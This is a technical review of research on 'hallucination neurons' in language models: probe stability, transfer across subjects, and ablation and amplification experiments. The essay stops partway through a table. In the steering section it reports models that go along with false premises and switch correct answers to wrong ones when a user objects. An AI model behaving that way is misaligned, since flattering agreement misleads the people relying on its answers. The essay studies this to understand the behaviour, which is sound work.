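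Ambiguity differs from ignorance. A model may know who was president of every country in 1989 and still be unable to tell which country the user means. The question about Hasek's Stanley Cups is clear, but the model doesn't know the answer. Ignorance also varies between models, while a question's ambiguity is the same for all of them.

An ambiguity detector would therefore miss most hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which are mostly unambiguous. It classified 89% to 98.5% of them as clear, as it should, but models also get many TriviaQA questions wrong, and the detector would not flag most of those.

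The entries may not represent ambiguity at all. The entry in Mistral is number 2070. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream take enormous values at a few tokens, such as the first one, and that these values hardly depend on the text. In Mistral 7B, they found these values at entry 2070. They used a slightly different version of the model, but they also found that these entries mostly stay the same after fine-tuning.

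A nearly constant value can't carry much information about a question's meaning. When Sun and colleagues replaced the largest such values in Llama 2 7B with their averages, the model's mean accuracy on five tests fell only from 68.95% to 68.94%. But averaging such a value over a question's tokens can make it depend on the question's length. Suppose the value is 400 at the first token and close to zero everywhere else. The average is about 50 for a question with eight tokens and 40 for a question with ten. Clear questions in these pairs tend to be longer because they contain the detail that the unclear ones lack, so a probe could separate the two groups by length alone.

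*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that when a Mistral 7B prompt begins with the usual start-of-text marker, the enormous value appears at that marker, and the first punctuation mark no longer has one. The number of enormous values therefore varies less from question to question, which would make the average depend more closely on length.

This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why shifting the entry led to sensible refusals. One easy test would be to train a classifier only on the number of tokens in each question. Another would be to rewrite the pairs so that both versions have the same length. If the single entry still separated the two versions, the case for a dedicated ambiguity unit would be much stronger.

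## Does the search find the same neurons each time?

When researchers repeat the search for H-neurons on resampled versions of the same data, they find about two thirds of the original neurons again. When they use a different set of questions, they find few or none of them. Yet the new neurons often predict false answers about as well as the old ones did, because many different groups of neurons carry the signal and each search finds one of these groups.

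### Why an accurate probe can pick arbitrary neurons

The search uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the probe's weights and multiplies the total by a constant, λ. Suppose two neurons have identical values on every answer, and the probe needs a total weight of 6 on the pair. The penalty is 6λ whether the probe puts all 6 on one neuron or 3 on each. If their values differ slightly and one neuron fits this sample better, the best solution puts all the weight on that neuron and drops the other from the list. With a different sample, the probe might keep the other neuron. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is 36λ for one neuron alone and 18λ for an even split, so the probe keeps both.

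*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves that this happens in a simple case. An outcome depends on a strong hidden quantity and a weaker one that researchers can measure directly. Researchers also have two stand-ins for the hidden quantity, each with a little random noise. As the penalty loosens, one of the stand-ins enters the model first, and each is equally likely to do so. With enough data, the weaker quantity almost always enters next, ahead of the second stand-in. The proof covers linear regression. The H-neuron search uses logistic regression, but the same trade-off between fit and penalty applies.

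Researchers often check a selection by repeating it on random halves of the data and trusting the variables that come up most often. Faletto and Bien simulated this with ten stand-ins for the hidden quantity, ten weak but genuine predictors and 80 irrelevant variables. The stand-ins split the selections between them, so each came up less often than many of the weak predictors. In a language model, a weak neuron with no near-copies could therefore look more stable than a strong neuron with ten near-copies. Faletto and Bien propose counting how often the method selects any member of a group of near-copies.

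### How weak neurons add up

The choice can be arbitrary even if no two neurons are alike. Imagine 100 neurons that vary independently, each with an average activation 0.2 standard deviations higher before false answers than before true ones. If the activations follow bell curves, a gap of d standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Adding up n of these neurons multiplies the gap by n but the random variation only by √n, so d becomes 0.2√n.

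| Neurons added together | Gap (d) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

Any 50 of the neurons reach an AUROC of 0.84, and leaving one neuron out of the full set lowers the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.920. A search would still rank the neurons. But with 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, their measured gaps between the two would range from about 0.1 to 0.3 by chance, so a new sample would produce a different ranking.

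Real neurons share some of their random variation, which limits how much they gain from being combined. If the variation of every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the gap would be

d = 0.2 × √(n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)))

A hundred such neurons would reach an AUROC of only 0.67, and a million would do no better. If a real detector stops improving after a few hundred neurons, it is probably because the extra ones mostly repeat information it already has.

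### Repeating the original search

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They ran it separately on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. In all six combinations of model and dataset, two to nine neurons were enough to predict false answers better than chance, with an AUROC from 0.61 to 0.97.

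Cavus and colleagues write that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different measures. Their figures are the AUROC minus 0.5, while those they quote from Gao and colleagues are the advantage in accuracy over random neurons, for Gemma 3 4B. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on true and false answers, allows a fairer comparison. For probes trained on TriviaQA, Cavus and colleagues obtained 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ, while the original figures were 77%, 71% and 71%. They used 9 neurons instead of about 35, so their work replicates the detection result well but doesn't improve on it.

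Cavus and colleagues also label responses differently from the original study. They count an explicit refusal as incorrect, so a question that the model declined all ten times would go into the "hallucinated" group. The original study left such questions out. Some of the neurons Cavus and colleagues selected may therefore respond when the model declines to answer.

The researchers then tested how robust each selection in Gemma 3 4B was. They looked for other neurons that correlated with the selected ones at more than 0.7, repeated the search on five random resamples of the data, and compared the selected neurons with the top neurons under an L2 penalty. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The TriviaQA row comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons.

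| Questions | Neurons selected | Have a close substitute | Overlap between resamples | Also at the top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 have a close substitute, but how close varies widely. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variation, while two with a correlation of 0.97, near the highest in the study, share 94%. A neuron that correlates with a good predictor may still be a worse predictor. The direct test would be to delete the selected neurons, run the search again and see how much accuracy falls, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have a close substitute. If nearly all of them do, the result applies to the feed-forward layers in general and isn't specific to H-neurons.

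An overlap of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons have about six in common. Two random sets of ten, out of 348,160, would almost never share even one, so the search is clearly finding something in the data. But some of the agreement comes from the resampling itself, because each resample draws from the same examples and any two resamples share many of them.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports a very similar figure, an average overlap of 0.467 when the researchers retrained their probes with different random seeds. They took it as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, while Cavus and colleagues took theirs as a warning that the selection isn't unique. Both can be right. If a probe keeps finding members of the same few groups of near-copies, it has found a real signal but hasn't shown that any one neuron is special. Faletto and Bien's method of counting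 by group would show whether this happens.

Agreement was much weaker across datasets. In Gemma 3 4B, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three selections.

### The neurons that recur

The search selected a few neurons repeatedly. The strongest candidate is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which it selected in Gemma 3 4B on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma 4B on BioASQ. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 also appeared three times, in Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA and NQ-Open and in MedGemma 4B on BioASQ. If the search picked at random from hundreds of thousands of neurons, repeats like these would be practically impossible.

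These two neurons are the best candidates so far for individual hallucination neurons in this model, but Cavus and colleagues didn't test either one alone, as a detector or by removing it. They suggest both neurons as targets for later experiments. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so a selected neuron may be more active on true answers than on false ones. A neuron could also recur because it is consistently the clearest member of a large group. It would then be a convenient place to read the signal, but the rest of the group might carry it just as well if that neuron were removed.

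The recurrence in MedGemma is also less surprising than it would be in an unrelated model, because the two models belong to the same family. Neuron 4146 can be "the same neuron" in both only because they have a common origin, and in a separately trained model that number would refer to an unrelated neuron.

### Selected neurons against random ones

If a signal is concentrated in a few neurons, random neurons should be much worse at detecting it. *Readable but Not Controllable* tests this with about 21,000 medical questions for each of four models. The researchers took the layer where a probe worked best and ranked its neurons by how well each one alone separated wrong answers from right ones, measured by AUROC. A neuron that was less active for wrong answers counted as much as one that was more active. They then trained probes on the top neurons and on the same number of random neurons.

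The selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in groups of fewer than about 50. By about 300, random neurons did just as well. In every model, 500 random neurons also did better than the full layer of 11,008 or 14,336, probably because a probe with that many weights learns accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers also tried an L1 penalty, which kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer. Gao and colleagues' searches had kept between about 9 and 240 neurons in an entire model. The count depends on the strength of the penalty and the amount of data, so the difference doesn't mean that medical errors involve more neurons.

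The paper gives no AUROC for the best single neuron in its text or tables, but it gives the neuron's gap between wrong and correct answers, which ranges from 0.92 to 1.28 standard deviations. This is several times larger than in the imaginary example. If the values follow bell curves, the formula above converts these gaps into an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.82. The table compares these estimates with the larger groups. Its second column shows what someone could achieve by knowing only which of the four datasets a question came from.

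| Model | Dataset alone | Best single neuron (estimate) | 500 random neurons | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In two models, the estimate for one neuron is higher than the best probe's score, a sign that the bell-curve assumption is inaccurate. Even so, a single neuron in those models seems to do nearly as well as hundreds.

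Knowing only which dataset a question came from predicts the models' errors nearly as well as the probes do. The models got 22% to 75% of the exam questions wrong, but only 2% to 7% of the questions in one set about biomedical research. A neuron that responded to the format of an exam question would therefore look like a good error detector on the combined data. For PMC-LLaMA, the dataset accounts for almost all of the probe's performance. Within either set of exam questions, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA scored only 0.55 to 0.58.

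This weakens both the claim that the hallucination signal is spread across the layer and any claim for the single neuron. Almost any few hundred neurons can probably tell an exam question from a question about a research paper. Llama 3.1 8B provides better evidence, because its probe scored 0.78 and 0.85 within the two exam sets. Settling the matter would require repeating the comparison of random and selected neurons within each dataset.

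Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) avoided much of this problem in *NeuroActiSep*. They asked three models to complete factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, and paired each wrong completion with a correct one about a different fact of the same type. They ranked the neurons in all layers by how far their average contribution at the end of the prompt differed between wrong and correct completions. Each probe then used as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which is 4,096 in the Mistral and Llama models. The table shows the AUROC on held-out statements.

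| Neurons used | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Randomly chosen neurons did slightly better than the ones the researchers had selected. Many of the highest-ranked neurons come from the later layers and may carry the same information, whereas a random draw covers the whole network. The lowest-ranked neurons were close to useless, so not every neuron carries the signal, but a random draw works because it includes enough that do.

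The success of random neurons is less surprising given how this study computed its features. In these models, one part of each neuron's input passes through a "gate", and each feature is the neuron's activation minus the value entering that gate. That value is a weighted sum of the residual stream, so each feature includes direct information about the residual stream. Thousands of different weighted sums can recover nearly all the information in the residual stream, whichever neurons they come from. This also applies to ordinary activations, to a lesser extent, because every neuron starts from a weighted sum of the same residual stream.

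Very small groups are a better test of whether particular neurons matter. Derogar Odolou and colleagues took the neurons they had ranked on CounterFact and trained new probes on them for TriviaQA. For comparison, they drew 250 random groups with the same number of neurons from each layer. In groups of 4 to 256 neurons, the selected neurons always beat the average random group, with the largest advantage in the smallest groups. A probe on just 16 selected neurons outperformed a linear probe on the full residual stream at the last layer in all three models, although the last layer is often not the best place to read the signal.

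The results were less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The selected neurons never beat the random average in Qwen, and in the other two models they did only in groups of up to 64 or 128 neurons. This is an important weakness because an alarm for unfamiliar subjects would miss familiar falsehoods.

A probe can be accurate even when its neurons were poorly chosen, so comparisons with random neurons are necessary. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) separates the quality of the probe from the quality of the neuron ranking by pairing one method's probe with another method's ranking. In some cases, a suitable probe with a random or even deliberately bad ranking beat a different probe with its supposedly best ranking.

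### Different tokens and different measures

The list of neurons also depends on where and how researchers measure activity. For the medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable* compared the top 50 neurons at different token positions.

The overlap was at most three of the 50 neurons, and fewer than one on average in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron's rank at one position barely predicted its rank at the other.

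The overall pattern of activity changed much less. The researchers measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when questions that produce similar activity in one group of neurons also produce similar activity in the other. For the top 500 neurons at each position, CKA was between 0.86 and 0.95. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the same information about errors but expresses it through different neurons.

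That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. CKA reflects the largest differences between the questions, which in this mixture of datasets may well be differences in format, so two random groups of 500 neurons might score just as high. The low overlap may simply be the result of comparing neurons from different layers, where there is no reason for the same neuron numbers to recur. The best layer for detecting errors differed between the two positions in every model.

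Changing the measure had a similar effect. The researchers ranked neurons once by CETT and once by the output of the gate, one of the two factors in a neuron's activation in these models. Probes using either measure had nearly the same AUROC, usually within 0.003, but the two rankings shared only about one to four of their top 50 neurons.

### From one subject to another

A hallucination neuron should work across subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports the most extensive test of this. The researchers trained sparse probes on each of six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every probe on every subject. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a probe was trained on but only 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance.

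| Subject | Task | AUROC on the same subject | Average AUROC on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions in free text | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Law | Choose one of five legal holdings | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Finance | Classify a sentence's sentiment in three categories | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Science | Answer school questions with four options | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Morality | Make a two-way moral judgement | 0.85 | 0.57 |
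| Code | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The gap appeared in all five models. Code was difficult even for probes trained on it, but the gap remains when code is excluded, with averages of 0.82 and 0.59 for the other five subjects. The paper concludes that different subjects involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

The tasks don't support such a broad conclusion. Only the trivia questions require the model to state a fact in its own words. A model that labels a sentence about a company "neutral" when the annotators chose "positive" has misclassified it, but has hardly hallucinated. The same is true of a disputed moral judgement. The experiment shows only that signs of error on one kind of task often don't predict errors on another.

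The tasks differ in format as well as subject, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. The researchers suggest that both subjects depend on structured reasoning, but these are also the only two tasks with four or five answer options. In Mistral 7B, the probe trained on law scored 0.87 on science and 0.35 on trivia.

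The medical study shows that transfer can fail even when all the questions are about medicine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes trained on the two sets of exam questions scored 0.76 and 0.82 on each other's set. The probes trained on the two sets of research questions scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams. Format can't fully explain the failures, because one of the exam probes scored 0.86 on a set of research questions.

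Fixed answers create another shortcut, because a neuron can help predict errors by tracking which answer the model chose rather than whether that answer is true. Suppose a model inspects 1,000 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable, and says "yes" too readily. It gives 450 correct and 350 wrong "yes" answers, and 150 correct and 50 wrong "no" answers. A neuron that fires whenever the answer is "yes" would be active for 87.5% of the errors and 75% of the correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.56. On a task where the model says "no" too readily, the same neuron's AUROC would fall to 0.44.

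This could explain why some probes did much worse than chance on a new subject. In the Nemotron model, for example, the code probe scored 0.21 on moral judgements. The researchers interpret such results as evidence that neurons signalling errors in one subject signal correct answers in another. They may be right about the neurons, but a bias towards certain answers would produce the same pattern without any separate mechanisms for hallucination.

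Some of the individual scores are also unreliable. The test sets contained between 26 and 264 examples, and the smallest was the set of moral judgements for Llama 3.1 8B. If half of those 26 judgements were wrong, a useless probe would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. But small test sets can't explain the average gap, which was calculated from 150 transfers, or a score as low as 0.21 on 66 examples.

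Transfer seems much better when the task stays the same. Cavus and colleagues took probes trained on one of their three sets of open-ended questions in Gemma 3 4B and tested them on another without retraining.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

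All six transfers beat chance, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.83 for probes tested on their own dataset. The trivia probe did slightly better on NQ-Open than the probe trained on NQ-Open. These results agree with the transfer from trivia to biomedical questions that Gao and colleagues reported, and they are the more relevant evidence for hallucination as defined here. They cover only one small model and two broad areas, general knowledge and biomedicine.

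The BioASQ probe scored almost perfectly on its own questions, but its AUROC fell to about 0.64 on the other two sets, and its balanced accuracy there was 50%, no better than guessing. It still ranked false answers somewhat above true ones on those sets, but the cut-off it had learned from BioASQ was useless there. Anyone applying the probe to trivia would need labelled trivia answers to set a new cut-off. Part of its BioASQ score may come from a quirk of that dataset, such as the way the labelling rule treats refusals.

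A probe can also transfer when a fresh search finds different neurons. The NQ-Open probe reached 0.81 on BioASQ, although Cavus and colleagues found no neuron in common between the selections from those two datasets. A probe may also fail to transfer because the same neurons are informative about the new subject but need different weights, as in Derogar Odolou and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA. Whether a probe transfers therefore doesn't prove whether the neurons are the same.

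## What happens when the suspected neurons are turned down or up?

Turning H-neurons up makes models go along with false premises and mistaken objections more often, but turning them down doesn't reliably make factual answers more accurate. Four experiments have tested this, and their results conflict less than they seem to because they measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Control | Outcome | Result |
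|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | H-neurons in six models, multiplied by 0 to 3 | No random neurons | Compliance with false premises, misleading context and mistaken objections | Mostly rises with the factor |
| Cavus and colleagues | 9 neurons in one model and 7 in another, multiplied by 0 or 2 | Random neurons from the same layers | Correct answers | Falls from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia when the neurons are off |
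| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | H-neurons in three models, multiplied by 0 to 3 | Random neurons | Wrong answers | Changes by less than one percentage point |
| *Readable but Not Controllable* | Selected neurons in one layer of each of four models, steered at several strengths | Random neurons | Correct answers | No significant advantage in 16 comparisons |

### Turning the neurons up makes models more compliant

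Gao and colleagues scaled only the H-neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when an answer is false. Scaling a neuron's activation scales its CETT by nearly the same factor, because one neuron adds so little to its layer's output. For example, tripling the activation of a neuron with a CETT of 0.05 raises its CETT to between 0.136 and 0.167, depending on the direction of its output relative to the rest of the layer's.

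The researchers suspected that false answers are one form of over-compliance, in which a model gives the user an answer because the user seems to expect one. If so, the same neurons should affect other kinds of undue agreement. They tested three kinds, as well as compliance with harmful requests:

- **False premises.** The question assumes something untrue, such as that cats have feathers. The model complies if it answers without correcting the assumption.
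- **Misleading context.** The prompt contains invented information, such as a false claim about Marie Curie. The model complies if it chooses the answer that the information supports.
- **Mistaken objections.** The model gives a correct answer, and the user says that it doesn't seem right and asks if the model is sure. The model complies if it switches to a wrong answer.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all of these tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. The paper gives no units, but if these are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 would add about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones, and switching the neurons off in a normal model (from 1 to 0) would reduce compliance by only two or three points.

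In some models, however, compliance with false premises fluctuated or dipped at intermediate factors. Gemma 3 4B gave in to mistaken objections more often at first, then less often as the factor kept rising. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification can push a model's activity outside its normal range. They also acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control", because a useful method has to reduce hallucination without making the model less helpful.

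Without a random-neuron control, it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to H-neurons. A damaged model might miss a false premise or change its answers erratically, and both would count as compliance. However, damage should raise compliance scores whether the neurons are turned up or down, and turning the neurons down generally lowered the scores. Damage also doesn't explain the rise on misleading context well, because the model has to understand the context to choose the answer that the context supports. So the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

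It is less clear whether this is *over*-compliance. In the misleading-context test, the researchers asked the model to answer from the information provided, so a model that did was following instructions. That result may show only that H-neurons make a model rely more on its prompt.

### Turning them down doesn't make answers more accurate

When Cavus and colleagues zeroed nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the model's accuracy on 500 trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. If H-neurons cause errors, removing them should have raised accuracy. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

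Changing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points from normal, to 48.2%. That is more than half of the 2.4-point drop from changing the selected neurons. The extra effect of the selected neurons was therefore one point, or five questions out of 500.

In MedGemma 4B, zeroing seven selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%, and doubling them lowered it to 46.7%. Changing random neurons instead raised it to 50.4%. That rise is twice as large as the drop from zeroing the selected neurons, which suggests that disturbing almost any neurons can change accuracy by this much.

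Cavus and colleagues report that both drops are statistically significant and take this as support for the causal claim. But they tested the significance of suppression only against no intervention, not against the random neurons. The p-values may also be too low. A drop of 2.4 points is 12 questions out of 500, which would give p < 0.001 only if almost every changed answer went from right to wrong. That is unlikely, so the test probably pooled the five runs of the experiment. The runs probably used the same questions, because accuracy varied by only about 0.4 points between them, whereas fresh samples of 500 questions would vary by about 2 points. Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes p-values too low.

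The choice of neurons could also explain a small drop, since some of those that Cavus and colleagues switched off may contribute more to true answers.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports even smaller effects. The researchers scaled the activations of H-neurons in Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 held-out questions per subject. Setting the activations to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. If these neurons caused errors, both changes should have gone the other way. If the test covered all six subjects in all three models, 0.19 points is about seven answers out of 3,600. The paper concludes that H-neurons can help detect hallucinations but not control them.

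This test could have missed a small effect. Most of the tasks had a fixed set of answers, and the models always gave their top choice. If an intervention lowered the probability of a wrong option from 80% to 60%, the recorded answer would stay the same.

*Readable but Not Controllable* partly addresses this by also measuring the probability of the correct answer, which showed no clear trend as the intervention became stronger. Changing the selected neurons moved the outcome by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.0002 to 0.0096, so any extra effect of the selected neurons is probably less than one percentage point.

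None of the 16 combinations of model and question set showed a significant advantage after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting one. Llama 3.1 8B got only 89 of 4,992 questions wrong in one set, so a held-out fifth would contain about 18 errors. The exam questions are more informative because the models made hundreds of errors on them. The researchers intervened on only one layer at a time, which leaves open whether changing neurons in several layers would work better.

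### Neurons for invented references

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports that turning neurons down reduced errors. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 32B for computer science references and searched separately for neurons linked to errors in each part, such as the title or the authors. They selected between 30 and 224 neurons per part. The table shows the percentage of references in which each part was correct when they scaled the neurons selected for that part. They switched the random neurons off.

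| Part | Normal | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Titles and authors improved by more than six points each, but years and venues got worse. Each condition had only about 100 references (ten topics, two citation styles and five references per request), so six points is about six references. Other interventions produced similar gains by accident. For example, quadrupling the neurons selected for DOI errors also raised author accuracy to 23.7% and venue accuracy by 11 points.

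Amplification had a much larger effect, but it wasn't specific to titles. Quadrupling the title neurons' activation reduced correct titles to 4.7%, correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%. This looks more like a general breakdown in recalling references than a mechanism for inventing titles. Doubling their activation lowered title accuracy by only three percentage points.

The advantage over random neurons was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The comparison is also odd because switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, even though they were a tiny fraction of the model's 1.77 million neurons. The other experiments found much smaller effects from random neurons. Much of the apparent advantage therefore comes from the random group's large drop in accuracy.

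If the gains are real, one reason could be that the model chooses which papers to cite. An intervention that steered it towards better-known papers would improve its references without adding to its knowledge. That wouldn't work for a trivia question, which has a fixed answer.

### Silencing a neuron can't supply a missing fact

Suppose a model has never learned how many Stanley Cups Dominik Hasek won. Switching off a neuron might stop it from saying "four", but it can't supply the correct answer, "two". The best result would be for the model to say that it doesn't know. Suppression can improve accuracy only when the model has the right answer available but something makes it give a wrong one, as in the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues studied.

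Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether H-neurons cause hallucination. Imagine that switching them off had this effect on 100 questions:

| | Correct | False | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Share of attempted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 56% |
| Neurons off | 48 | 22 | 30 | 48% | 69% |

False answers fall by almost half, but accuracy also goes down. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the intervention did slight harm. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so the drop they found is compatible with this kind of improvement, although their results don't show that it happened. The scoring in the other two accuracy experiments probably also doesn't distinguish false answers from admissions of ignorance.

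A fair test therefore has to count abstentions separately, on questions the model can answer as well as on those it can't.

### Experiments that measure abstention

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured abstention, but they intervened on attention heads and whole feed-forward layers rather than individual neurons. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the information needed to answer them.

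Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores of the top token that could begin an answer and the top token that could begin an abstention. The higher-scoring token matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. The researchers then looked for components that mattered for this choice and found a small group in every model, typically about 5% of the components. Some components in the group promoted answering and others promoted abstaining.

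Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also decline more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). The two changes were nearly the same size, so the models became more cautious but hardly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

Even with these components turned up to 1,000 times their normal output, the models still answered some unanswerable questions, and the result was nearly the same as at 100 times. Normalisation rescales the residual stream, so once one component's output dominates the stream, making that output larger changes little. In contrast, amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions.

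Less intuitively, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the answering components, the models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than from answering to abstaining. The researchers' explanation is that these components also help the model separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The label given to a component or neuron may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

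Reading the components worked better than scaling them. A small classifier that used their contributions to decide when to abstain was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference. It also cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models' activity contained information that their choices didn't fully reflect, which fits Karpathy's idea of a weakly wired signal. However, the study didn't cover false answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Hasek.

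Other work suggests that a model's confidence is separate from the rule it uses to act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that internal confidence guides abstention. Changing the confidence threshold in a model's instructions changed how often it abstained but left its internal confidence essentially the same. A neuron could therefore track confidence accurately without setting the threshold for answering.

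In the closest experiment on single units, Zhang and colleagues shifted one to three entries of the residual stream to make models decline ambiguous questions. Shifting the entries the other way led the models to answer between 17% and 56% of the ambiguous questions they had previously declined. Other entries also contribute to the effect, since shifting the top 100 entries instead of one in Mistral 7B raised the abstention rate on one question set from 18% to 38%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes abstaining because a question is unclear from abstaining because the model lacks the knowledge, and the results for these entries are evidence only about the first.

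*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses controls that would also suit experiments on H-neurons. It tests separately whether steering makes a model abstain on questions it had answered, and whether steering stops the model from abstaining on unanswerable ones. It counts incoherent replies as failures and compares the results with steering of the same strength in a random direction. Each test has 100 questions, so a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

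### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the experiments measured different outcomes. H-neurons could make a model more likely to go along with a prompt without affecting which fact it recalls. Turning them up would then increase compliance but have little effect on trivia accuracy, as the experiments found. Differences between models are a less likely explanation, because Gao and colleagues and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* both tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A direct test, which none of the four experiments reports, would be to scale the neurons on questions about invented things and count how often the model answers that it doesn't know.

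The number of neurons may matter too. Gao and colleagues' groups ranged from about 9 to about 240 neurons, while Cavus and colleagues changed at most 9, which may be too few to affect many answers. But group size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues found only about 9 H-neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and still report a general rise in compliance across their models.

Other neurons could also compensate, since most of the ones that Cavus and colleagues selected have close substitutes. Compensation would explain weak effects from suppression better than from amplification. If ten similar neurons each push the model towards a false answer, silencing one leaves nine, but tripling one neuron's output adds as much push as two extra neurons. Later layers could still counteract the increase, or it could be too small to change the answer. Even so, neither suppression nor amplification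 clearly changed accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that these neurons cause factual errors.

The neurons may instead reflect a state that other parts of the model produce. For example, failed recall could both cause a false answer and activate an H-neuron. Changing the neuron would then not fix the recall. This is plausible because researchers select H-neurons by their activity on the answer tokens, when the model may already be generating the mistake.

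For factual errors, the evidence currently favours this last explanation, at least for the small groups of neurons that researchers have tested. For compliance, Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the neurons have some influence, but a comparison with random neurons is needed to show how much of that influence is specific to these neurons.

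## Is the signal a direction spread across many neurons?

Directions have passed some tests that individual neurons have not. In Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, one direction in the residual stream responds to unfamiliar basketball players, films, songs and cities, and strengthening it makes the model decline almost every question about them. Researchers have found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both models, though, the signal mainly reflects whether a name is familiar, so it can miss false answers about familiar names.

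### How mixed neurons can form a clean direction

Suppose that each prompt is in either English or French and asks about a name that is either familiar or unfamiliar. Neuron A has an activation of 3 for French text, and neuron B has an activation of 3 for English text. An unfamiliar name adds 1 to the activation of both neurons.

| Prompt | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
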